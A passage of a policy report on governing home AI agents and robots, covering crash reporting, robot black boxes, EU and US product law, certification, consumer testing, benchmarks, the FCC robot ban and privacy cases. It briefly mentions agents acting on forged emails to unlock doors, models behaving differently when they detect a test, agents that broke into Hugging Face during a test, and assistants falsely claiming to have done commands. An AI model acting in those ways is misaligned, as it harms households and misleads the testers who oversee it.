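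A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to a hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that required a vehicle to be towed. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified customer complaint or newspaper article.

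In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, asked the White House budget office to approve it for three more years, and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also refused to require independent verification or tamper-evident ledgers such as hash chains, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that the agency can investigate suspicious cases itself.

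A case from this year shows how reports of minor crashes can lead to a repair. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA opened an investigation in May after identifying 16 crashes of Avride's self-driving cars in Texas. The worst involved one minor injury. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because earlier software could change lanes without yielding. It was to update all of them by the end of the month. If the crashes had been handled only as separate insurance claims, that pattern might never have been noticed.

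The reports are less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send it data may report more crashes than one that relies on calls from customers. Companies also don't have to say how far their vehicles drove. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work, but the group's earlier *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* complained that the revised order did little about underreporting.

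Home agents would make this problem worse. Amazon runs Alexa+ on its own servers, so it could detect many failures itself, but a volunteer whose connector links an agent to Home Assistant may never learn that the agent opened a door. A regulator that published only the raw counts could make the company with the best monitoring look the most dangerous, so the regulator would also need to publish how many homes use each agent.

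### A black box for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robots and responsible technology in Bristol and Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would also record the internal states of any software that applies ethical rules to the robot's choices, so that an investigator could find out why the robot chose wrongly.

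Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. The others hold what the robot did. They have fields for:

- the position each motor was told to reach and the position it reached
- sensor readings, camera images and sound
- commands from people and the robot's replies
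- a code for each decision, with a reason

By default, the robot would save motor and sensor data every two seconds and an image perhaps every ten. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't disturb the robot.

The field for reasons is the main advance on a car's recorder. In the draft's example, the code for a left turn comes with the words "obstacle detected". But the field is optional, as are those for motors, sensors, commands and the robot's version number, so a manufacturer could comply with a box that stored little more than the time. Each record also carries a checksum, which the draft bases on a non-cryptographic hash. This can reveal accidental damage but gives little protection against someone who edits a record and recalculates the checksum.

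*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that IEEE 7001, a published standard, sets testable levels of transparency for each of five groups who need explanations: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer could therefore demand a high level for investigators even from a robot that explains little to its user. The standard can be used to assess an existing product or to write requirements for a new one, but compliance is voluntary.

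### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested whether the box would help by staging accidents and having volunteers investigate them. In July 2022 it held a full trial with a Pepper care robot, in which five volunteers acted out the scene. A third trial followed in February 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* (2024).

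*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports on that trial. A volunteer playing Paul, a warehouse worker, wore a powered frame that helps with lifting. In the story, Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept working without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face. Two investigators, who knew only the type of robot involved, inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and read the black box, which was designed to save 12 values a second.

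In the falling-box case, every value in the data dropped to zero at the moment of the accident, so the investigators concluded that the frame had lost power. They were right, since the organizers had planned a power cut. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the frame from freezing under a load.

The investigators were much less sure about the scuffle. Mike claimed that Paul had used the frame's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement by the frame, which supported Paul's account. But an unplanned fault had stopped the box from recording the sensors on Paul's muscles, so the investigators could not rule out a push. They recommended an alarm for failed sensors.

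The trial supports the case for recorders, though a total loss of power is about the easiest fault to find in a log. The investigators never had to work out why software took a harmful action, which is the usual problem with an agent. They also had cooperative witnesses on the same day, which a family that comes home to an open door does not have.

### Recording duties for machines in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 20, 2027, comes closest to legally requiring robots to have a recorder. Machines must keep a log of interventions in their safety software and of the versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behavior and some autonomy must also record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. For example, a robot arm that stops when it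 detects a child would have to record whether it detected one.

A version log would provide information that Alexa's and Google's histories lack. But both logs serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The regulation gives an injured person no right to see them, and its restrictive wording makes it uncertain whether a court could order a manufacturer to hand them over. The logging duties also don't cover every decision. If a robot safely carries the wrong medicine to a resident, its safety system may have nothing to record.

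The regulation doesn't cover most home devices. It excludes household appliances for domestic use, as well as audio and information technology equipment, if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws cover them. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi and a smart speaker are therefore excluded. A robot lawnmower is covered, because the European Commission's guidance on the older machinery law, which has a similar exclusion, doesn't count gardening machines as household appliances. Motorized garage doors are also machinery.

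The text of the law doesn't settle whether the exemption for household appliances covers humanoids. 1X could argue that a robot sold for tidying and laundry is a household appliance. A regulator could answer that lawmakers exempted washing machines and vacuum cleaners because their risks were familiar, and that a 30 kg machine that walks around children poses different risks. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the law better.

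The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act could add to these duties. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission must write the act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. Those requirements include the automatic logging in Article 12. A robot lawnmower whose AI counted as high-risk might then have to log more than its safety decisions. The change would not add logging duties for robots that the Machinery Regulation excludes.

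### Accident reports for home products

In the United States, companies that make or sell home products already have to report some dangers, even if nobody has been hurt. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can usually take up to ten working days to investigate first.

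Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer that learns its product has caused a death or serious harm to someone's health must notify the authorities of the country concerned through an online portal without undue delay. It must also report a product it considers dangerous, even before an accident, although other EU safety laws govern that duty for many products.

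Both laws can cover an agent's bad decision, although neither mentions one, because both focus on danger to people. Under the Commission's rules, a product that works as designed can still be defective if the design creates a risk of injury. Under the EU regulation, an accident can be reportable even if the product has no defect, and a product's learning and predictive functions are among the factors to consider in judging its safety.

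| What the agent does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks an empty house, and a thief takes a laptop | Probably not reportable | Not reportable as an accident |
| Turns off the heating, and a pipe bursts | Probably not, unless somebody could have been hurt | Not reportable as an accident |
| Turns off the heating, and a frail resident goes to a hospital with hypothermia | Probably reportable | Reportable |
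| Robot drops a pan and breaks a child's foot | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| Robot drops a pan next to a child | Reportable if it points to a defect or risk that could seriously injure someone | Only if the maker concludes that the robot is dangerous |

So the two losses most likely to hit the household in this report's examples, a burglary and a flood, would usually stay out of the official statistics. Both laws were written for products, so it is also less certain that either covers an agent sold purely as an online service. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, which would cover a hacked lock but not a misread email.

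Reports also don't reach the public as easily as NHTSA's crash data. American law generally bars the Commission from publishing a company's section 15(b) report until it takes formal action or agrees on a remedy. The same act limits secret settlements by requiring a manufacturer to tell the Commission if it settles or loses three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model within a set two-year period. Neither the American nor the European law requires the maker to save the data from an accident, so a report may arrive after the agent's records have expired.

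### When nothing crashes

Critics object that a machine can easily detect a car crash, while an agent's mistakes rarely produce such a clear signal. In the plumber example, the door opened normally at 13:00, and the household discovered the theft hours later. The decision that led to it was made at 11:42. If an agent wrote a faulty heating rule in October and the pipe froze in January, a recorder that saved only the last 20 seconds would hold nothing useful.

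Choosing other triggers would solve part of the problem. An agent could preserve its records whenever it unlocks an empty house, spends more than a set amount, or receives a signal from a smoke or water alarm. A robot could do so when it hits something with more force than expected or when somebody presses its stop button. A resident who finds a problem later could also press a button to preserve the records. Amazon already does a modest version of this with Alexa, keeping a copy of the transcript when a user reports an issue.

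The saved record would also have to include the entries that led to the incident, rather than everything from a fixed period before it. For the open door, the agent would save the unlock command, the email that changed the hour and the resident's original instruction. It could do this only if the log linked its entries, as supporters of verifiable records ask. Keeping such a log long enough takes little storage. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and each entry fills one kilobyte, three months take up about 27 megabytes.

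A robot's recorder needs far more storage than a car's. At the image size in the black box draft's example, a picture every ten seconds takes up about 2.7 gigabytes a day. The draft's recorder therefore runs continuously, without any trigger, and overwrites the oldest entries when its memory is full. This works if somebody notices the harm before the relevant entries are overwritten. It also fills the recorder with pictures of family life, which a car's recorder doesn't collect.

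Triggers can also fire too often. A humanoid that makes 100 mistakes a day, as in the calculation by Rachman and colleagues, would produce 36,500 reports a year if every mistake counted, most of them about minor mistakes such as dropping a sock. The rules would need thresholds like NHTSA's, with quick reports for injuries, monthly reports for expensive damage, and only a local record of everything else.

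Outsiders can also reconstruct agents' behavior when there has been no crash. The independent evaluator METR did so in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Investigators need more than a list of commands for this, because such a list can show what an agent did but seldom why.

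Some harm builds up slowly, with no single event to trigger a recording. A thermostat agent might keep an elderly man's flat slightly too cold all winter, or a companion robot might make him anxious. *On the Investigation of Psychological Accidents Involving Social Robots Using Data Recorders* (Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka, 2025) addresses the second kind of case. For slow harm, a regulator would do better to look for patterns across many homes, such as complaints or unusually low temperatures, than to wait for a recorder to be triggered in one of them. Crash-style recording therefore suits robots best, because they can hurt someone in an instant. It also suits locks and payments if the agent saves the decisions that led to the action.

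## The case for independent testing and labels

An event recorder is useful only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of the fourth view of how to govern home agents want an outsider to test each product for faults before it goes on sale, and want the result shown on the box. They take electrical goods as their model. Few people who buy a toaster can tell whether its insulation is sound, and they don't need to, because a laboratory has checked the design against a published standard and the maker prints a mark on the base to show that it passed.

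An AI agent is harder for shoppers to inspect than a simple appliance. Someone who tries Alexa+ in a store can tell whether it understands a question, but not whether it would act on a forged email or open the door of an empty house. Consumer Reports' *How CR’s Testing Team is Boosting Security* calls security an "invisible attribute" for this reason.

Makers have little reason to improve what buyers can't see. Suppose one maker spends €4 per speaker on a check that stops the agent from unlocking an empty house, and a rival leaves the check out. The speakers look alike on the shelf, so buyers choose the cheaper one, and the careful maker is tempted to drop the check. A label would show buyers which speaker has it. A label could also protect people who didn't buy the speaker, such as the lodger in the plumber case. An insurer could require a certified agent before covering theft, and a landlord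 could require one before letting a tenant connect the front door.

### Four things an auditor can examine

A certificate is a testing body's formal statement that a product met a named standard when the body examined it, so its value to a household depends on what the standard covers. Existing audits fall into four groups.

| What the auditor examines | Question for a home | Schemes open to home products | Who has used them |
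|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and mechanical safety | Can the robot burn, shock or crush someone? | ISO 13482 and perhaps UL 3300 for robots; older standards for vacuums and appliances | Makers of care robots, household robots and humanoids |
| Cybersecurity | Can a stranger take over the device? | Singapore's label and UL's security rating; the US Cyber Trust Mark is not yet available | Samsung, for appliances and a robot vacuum |
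| Company management | Does the company have a working process for handling risks? | ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI | Chamberlain, which makes garage door openers, and Anthropic |
| The agent's own decisions | Does the agent choose the right action? | UL 3115 in principle; a South Korean certificate for AI reliability | Makers of energy and building systems; Samsung, for object recognition |

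Management audits are the least direct check on a product's security. The auditor reads a company's policies, interviews staff and checks that they follow its procedures, but doesn't have to test any product. These audits can also miss gaps in how a company handles security flaws. In 2024 Chamberlain held an ISO 27001 certificate, yet Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that it had no dedicated contact for researchers who discovered a security flaw in its products. The company told them to write to its general communications address, but it had set up a dedicated contact by the following year.

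### Robots that must not hurt anyone

UL Solutions, one of the largest testing companies, grew out of a laboratory that tested electrical equipment for American fire insurers in the 1890s. In March 2026 it announced its first safety certificate for a robot that works among the public (UL Solutions, 2026). The certificate went to Tally, a robot made by Simbe that rolls through supermarkets and scans the shelves. The testers examined the robot and its charging dock for fire and electric shock hazards and checked that it moved safely. Nobody has trained shoppers to be near a robot, and the same is true of a family's guests.

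Tally's certificate is based on UL 3300, a standard for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. According to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), its scope includes service robots for commercial use that run without a trained person stepping in. It excludes toys, robot vacuums (which have their own standard), and robots meant to treat, steady or move people, including at home. UL Solutions' *Consumer and commercial robots* advertises testing for robots that operate in homes, but UL 3300's wording leaves unclear whether a humanoid sold to families for chores would qualify.

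Humanoid robots fit these categories badly because one robot can do many jobs. Carrying laundry might fall within UL 3300, but helping an old man out of his chair would count as moving a person, which the standard excludes. A software update could enable a robot to help people out of chairs when a laboratory had examined it only for carrying laundry.

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers some of the excluded robots. It applies to three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch things, devices that support a person's body, and machines that carry people. Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, was one of the first products to pass. The standard covers the hazards of wrong autonomous decisions as well as physical hazards such as sharp edges and hot batteries. The maker of a robot that fetches medicine should therefore consider what happens if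 it brings the wrong bottle. But the maker does this analysis itself, and the standard sets no general limit on how often the robot may be wrong.

Under UL 4600, which was developed mainly for self-driving vehicles, the maker instead writes a "safety case", a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. An assessor then looks for gaps. For a home agent, one claim might be that it will not unlock an empty house. The evidence could include the rule that blocks the command, test results, and a plan for monitoring the agent after sale. This suits agents better than a fixed list of tests, because no list can contain every instruction a family might give, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgment. The UL 4600 committee is still working out how to guide the standard's users. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence*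 (2026) announced a meeting in April to discuss an annex containing an example safety case.

Robot makers are already getting their products certified. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2026, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland gave certificates to several Chinese firms. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that AGIBOT's A3 Ultra robot received certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety. Functional safety concerns whether protective features, such as an emergency stop, still work when another part fails. Other certificates covered network security and performance, and the products included household robots. PR Newswire's Chinese announcement, *TÜV莱茵在IFA 2026为多款机器人产品颁证，助力中国企业拓展全球市场* (2026), lists the vacuum makers Ecovacs and Roborock among its keywords.

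These tests cover real dangers. A heavy robot that catches fire in a hallway would be worse than most bad decisions. But in the plumber case, the lock and the speaker could have passed every test and the door would still have opened at one o'clock.

### The American label that no product can carry yet

The more familiar danger with speakers and locks is that a stranger takes control of them. The United States has been preparing a label to address this since July 2023, when the White House launched the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary program for wireless consumer devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, set up the program's framework in March 2024. Under it, outside laboratories are to test the products, and private "label administrators" are to decide which ones may carry the mark.

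The program has had trouble keeping its administrators. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions to lead them. The FCC then began investigating the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew on December 19, 2025, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026). Another administrator had left in August 2025. In April 2026 the FCC named the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices, as the new leader (FCC, 2026). Much of the program remains undecided, as the ioXt Alliance's tasks include recommending standards, test procedures and the design of the label.

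The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) explains what is holding up the first label. The August notice added two administrators, but conditional approval does not let them authorize the mark. They first need accreditation for this program, which they can't get until the FCC adopts the standards and test procedures. They then have six months to get accredited. In October, Higginbotham's *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (2026) still described the mark as "planned".

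Makers can already buy security ratings from private companies. Samsung advertises one for its home appliances and a robot vacuum, issued by UL Solutions under a program that verifies marketing claims about security. Shoppers then have to learn what several private ratings mean, a problem that a single national mark was supposed to prevent.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain chose a legal minimum instead of a label. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) describes Britain as the first country to require makers of connected consumer products to accept reports of security flaws. Since April 29, 2024, makers have also had to stop using universal default passwords and publish how long they will supply security updates. Each maker declares its own compliance, and the law does not require a laboratory to verify it.

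There is some evidence that the law works. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) examined the popular makers on sale at a sample of retailers. At three British retailers, all of these makers gave researchers a way to report a flaw. Of all 491 makers checked worldwide, only 27.7% had both a reporting policy and a timetable for dealing with reports, a test based on the British rules. That share had more than doubled in 2024, the year the rules took effect.

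Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which started in 2020, is closer to the label that supporters of this view want, because it shows how thorough the check was. It has four levels:

1. The maker declares that the product meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password.
2. The maker also declares that it considered security throughout the design and life of the product.
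3. An approved laboratory analyzes the software for known weaknesses.
4. An approved laboratory attacks the product to see whether it can break in.

The label lets a buyer choosing a lock distinguish the maker's claims from a laboratory's findings. At the top level, outside testers have tried to break the lock's security, but they have not tested the judgment of the agent that controls it.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

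The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply to far more products than any voluntary label. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including the maker's cloud service if the product needs it to work. It would probably cover an Echo speaker's link to Alexa, but it might not cover a purely online agent that a resident connects to Home Assistant.

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report exploited security flaws and severe security incidents, sending a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will then have to assess security risks, ship products with secure settings, handle reports of flaws and normally supply security updates for at least five years.

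The act puts general-purpose smart home assistants and products with security functions, such as door locks, cameras and alarms, on a list of "important" products. The maker of an ordinary connected lamp can check its own product against the requirements. The maker of an assistant or a lock can do so only if it follows approved European standards that cover those requirements. Otherwise it has to bring in an outside body. Products carry the same CE mark either way, so most buyers won't know whether anyone independent examined their lock. Supporters of independent testing see this as the act's biggest weakness.

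Where the risks call for it, the act also requires a product to record and monitor "relevant internal activity", including access to data, services or functions and changes to them. Since the AI Act's logging duty seldom applies to home products, this rule is the closest thing in European law to a general duty for home agents to keep records.

The rule would give an inquiry only part of the record it needs. Its aim is to detect intruders, so a lock might log that an authorized agent connected at 12:59 and sent a command. The rule doesn't require the agent to keep the morning's instruction, the plumber's email or its reason for choosing one o'clock. It also requires an opt-out for the user, which makes sense for privacy, but in a shared house the resident who set up the agent could switch off a record that the lodger later needs. Makers could reduce this problem by logging when someone switches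 the records off and telling everyone who uses the door.

### What consumer testers find

Laboratories that certify products usually work for the makers, but Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys the products it tests. Among other things, its engineers check how connected devices handle updates, how long the maker promises support and whether logins are secure. If they find a flaw, they tell the maker and wait two weeks for a reply. If the maker replies, they give it 90 days to fix the flaw before they publish.

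Some of the flaws were basic. Strangers could take control of doorbells from the Chinese company Eken and view pictures from their cameras. Consumer Reports had trouble reporting this to Eken, which listed no security contact and answered only after the findings were public. Eken later fixed the flaws. The FCC also proposed fining Eken $734,872 for giving false information about the U.S. agent that FCC rules required it to name. Aqara's G5 Pro camera sent small unencrypted pictures over the internet. Some Asus routers sent Wi-Fi passwords in readable form, and the app for a Tenda router did the same with the administrator's password. Asus's first fix only encoded the passwords in a way anyone can reverse, and the testers had to explain that this wasn't encryption.

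The Asus case shows why a second test matters. A certifier that accepted the company's first answer would have approved a product with the same flaw.

European consumer groups do similar work. Euroconsumers' *Smart home empower consumers with data* describes tests of what data 13 popular devices send and who receives it.

Consumer Reports also surveys makers, which is cheaper than testing and covers more companies. The table gives the survey's question about a security contact for each year. The 2025 wording comes from the group's own summary of the survey, *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025).

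| Survey | Makers | Question | No dedicated contact | Formal policy for handling reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 75 | "Does your company have a published dedicated point of contact" for researchers who find a vulnerability? | 21 (28%) | 66% |
| July 2025 | 75 | Do makers "provide an easy way for a researcher to report potential cybersecurity problems"? | 10 (13%) | 51 (68%) |
| October 2026 | 80 | "Does your company publish a dedicated point of contact for security researchers?" | 11 (14%) | 53 (66%) |

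Several companies seem to have acted because of the first survey, and some told Consumer Reports that they had. The figures have barely changed since then, though the 2026 survey added new companies, three of which had no contact. (Higginbotham says 84% had an easy-to-find contact, slightly below what her list of 11 companies implies.) The makers of Genie garage doors and Orbit sprinklers added a contact in the past year, and Higginbotham suggests that the Cyber Resilience Act may be the reason. Lockly, which makes door locks, was on the list of companies without a contact in all three years.

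Consumer Reports looked for a contact itself, then sent each company a questionnaire that also asked how fast the company fixes flaws, whether it checks its other products for the same flaw, and whether it promises not to sue researchers who report responsibly. Only 25 of the 80 companies replied in 2026, compared with 52 of 75 the year before. For companies that didn't reply, Consumer Reports used any published policies. The detailed answers therefore probably describe the better companies.

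Results are worse outside the well-known brands. Panesar and colleagues started from bestseller lists at retailers around the world and found that researchers could reach only 199 of the 491 makers, or about 41%. Of the 68 makers added in 2025, only 16 had a reporting policy. The two surveys are consistent, because Amazon and Google have established reporting processes, while the makers of the cheapest cameras on online marketplaces often don't.

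A contact address gives only some indication of how a maker will respond to a flaw. A company with an excellent one can still sell an agent that opens doors at the wrong time. None of the survey's questions covered the decisions an AI system makes.

### Testing what the agent decides

UL 3115 is the first broad attempt at certifying decisions. UL Solutions (2025) published it on October 31, 2025 as an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria for technologies that have no established UL standard yet. The assessments cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and security. A product that passes can carry the UL mark.

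The first two certificates followed in March 2026, and neither went to a home product. UL Solutions (2026) certified a Qcells agent that helps manage energy in data centers and Omniconn software that runs heating, cooling and connected devices in large buildings. The Omniconn software does a job similar to a home agent's, but an office building has a facilities manager who can watch the system, and a family has nobody in that role. UL Solutions confirmed that the systems keep people in control but did not announce any error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes an agent may make and still pass.

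A South Korean certificate from 2023 covered a narrower claim that was easier for buyers to understand. The Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung's Bespoke Jet Bot AI vacuum received it for recognizing 20 types of objects, including cups, furniture and dogs. The examiners checked statistically whether the vacuum could do this regardless of an obstacle's brand or a dog's breed. An equivalent for an assistant might be a certificate that it asks for confirmation before unlocking an empty house.

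Researchers have built tests that a certifier could adapt. HomeBench, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, gives a language model instructions for a simulated smart home. Some instructions are invalid, such as a command for a device that the room doesn't have, and some involve several devices at once. A good assistant should carry out the valid instructions and report the invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the 13 models tested, correctly handled 0.0% of the invalid instructions for multiple devices.

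SafeAgentBench, by Yin and colleagues, tests robots in simulated rooms. Its 750 tasks include ordinary chores and dangerous requests, with ten kinds of hazard such as fire and electric shock. The most cautious of the nine agent designs tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that the researchers described in detail. Replacing the language model made little difference.

A robot can also cause harm during a reasonable chore. IS-Bench, by Lu and colleagues, checks whether the robot takes precautions at the right moment, such as turning off a stove after cooking. It contains 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. Telling the models to think about safety first made them take more precautions, but they often left the chore unfinished.

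These scores describe models from 2024 and 2025 that newer and much more capable ones have replaced, so they don't predict how Alexa+ or Gemini for Home would score today. The test designs are still useful. HomeBench would expose an assistant that claims to have carried out a command when it hasn't, and the results from IS-Bench show why a label should report usefulness alongside caution, since a robot that refuses every chore would score well if only safety were measured. A certifier would also have to test the whole product, because a model that is harmless in one speaker may be dangerous in another that can unlock doors.

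Showing that errors are rare also takes many trials. If an agent makes an error with probability p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a laboratory that wants 95% confidence that an agent wrongly opens the door less than once in 10,000 requests needs about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, if a million homes each made one request a day, agents would wrongly open about 100 doors daily.

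Simulated conversations are cheap enough that testers can run 30,000 trials of an assistant. Nobody could have a humanoid carry 30,000 pans of hot water past a child-sized dummy, so physical robots will need other evidence, such as limits on their force and speed. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble what families ask for.

### Doubts about the tester

The maker usually chooses and pays the testing company, so a tester that fails too many products may lose customers. UL Solutions sells advice on using AI responsibly as well as certificates for AI products. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which another body checks the tester's competence and impartiality. The FCC requires accreditation for the Cyber Trust Mark, which is one reason the mark is taking so long. Publishing the test results would also help, because researchers could try to reproduce them.

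Makers may also design products specifically to pass the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were on a test stand and cut their emissions until the test was over. An AI model may behave more carefully when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company intended that. A certifier could keep some tasks secret, change them often, and, like Consumer Reports, buy its samples in ordinary shops.

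Another doubt is whether testing can cover homes that combine products from different makers. A laboratory can test an agent with the ten most popular locks, but a household may use another lock, through a connector that a volunteer wrote last week. Certification would also cost that volunteer more than the connector earns. A label could list the combinations the laboratory tested. A certified lock could also require its own PIN whichever agent sends the command, which would protect even households whose combination was never tested.

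A shopper who sees a security label on an assistant may wrongly think that somebody has checked its judgment. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers of agents in general publish little about safety testing, so the shopper would have few sources to correct that impression. Because an update can change how an agent behaves, a label should at least name the software version that the laboratory tested.

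### Keeping robots out by origin

Governments can also block products without testing them. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that American security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. FCC (2026) quotes the agencies' finding that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely. New models of these robots generally can't get the authorization they need for sale in the United States.

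The definition in Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and work at a distance from a human operator. This includes humanoids. *The US Government's Robot Ban Also Includes Vacuums* (Campbell, 2026) and *Robotic vacuums swept up in new US crackdown over national security risks* (Chu, 2026) report that it also includes robot vacuums. A smart speaker or a door lock is outside the definition because it doesn't move, although either could do more to let a burglar in than a vacuum could.

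The rule depends on where a robot is made. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), to count as domestic, a robot generally has to be made in the United States, and domestic parts have to make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. A robot that Americans design but assemble abroad counts as foreign. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a wider shift from listing particular suppliers to restricting whole categories of technology.

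The best argument for this policy is that testing can't replace it. A laboratory examines the software a robot has today, but the maker can send different software tomorrow. If a foreign government can force a company to do that, a clean test result offers little protection. Where a robot is made is a rough clue to which government might apply that pressure.

But the policy applies that argument narrowly. According to the FCC, it doesn't affect robots that families already own, and shops can keep selling models that the agency authorized earlier. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that the makers of these robots can still send software updates. Millions of vacuums could therefore still receive the malicious update that the policy is meant to prevent. The policy also doesn't block the sale of a vacuum made in the United States with a weak password.

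Only the Department of War can exempt a robot. Schock (2026) reports in *US-Saugroboter-Bann* that applicants must present a plan for moving production to the United States, which would create American jobs but wouldn't fix a security flaw. Thirteen robot makers had exemptions by October 31. The only vacuum maker among them was Matic, an American start-up, while Roborock and Ecovacs had no exemption.

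## The case for household control and less recording

A robot vacuum can pass every security test and still, in normal use, photograph the bedroom and send the pictures to its maker. Supporters of the fifth view worry about this routine collection as much as about hacking. They argue that a full log of a home agent's activity is also a full record of what happens in the home, so the household should hold the log, as little data as possible should leave the house, and the agent should not record what nobody will need.

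Even a log that lists only device commands and orders, without conversations, can reveal private details. Suppose the heating switches to "away" at 8:10 every weekday, so a reader knows when the house is empty. On Thursday the agent opens the front door at 22:40 for somebody who doesn't live there, and on Friday it reorders a prescription. Those last two entries might reveal an affair and an illness.

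A company can't lose, sell or misuse data it never received. Supporters of household control and less recording can cite several cases in which companies mishandled data they had received.

### Children's recordings and bedroom videos

In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced two cases on the same day, one over Amazon's Alexa and one over Ring, the home camera company Amazon had bought in 2018. Both ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations.

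According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, it left transcripts in some of its databases. Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC adds that for at least a year 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' recordings, and many of them didn't need it for their work. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon also failed to delete some users' location data on request, a problem it noticed in early 2018 and did not fully fix until early 2022.

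Amazon paid a $25 million penalty and is under a court order that limits the data it can keep and use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the order requires Amazon to delete any child's profile that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. It also bars Amazon from using voice or location data to improve its products after a customer has told it to delete that data.

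The Ring case was worse. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until September 2017 every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could watch every customer's videos. In the summer of 2017 one employee viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. In May 2018 another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings. Hackers also got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, often by trying passwords stolen from other websites.

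Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC later sent 117,044 refunds averaging about $48. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete the recordings its staff had reviewed for research before March 2018 and, where technically possible, any models built from them. It also requires Ring to log each time an employee or contractor opens a customer's recording.

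That last duty complicates the argument for recording less. Ring could not say how many employees had spied on customers, because it had kept no proper record of who watched which videos. Households therefore need companies to keep more records of who views their data, even while holding less of it.

### Pictures from robot vacuums

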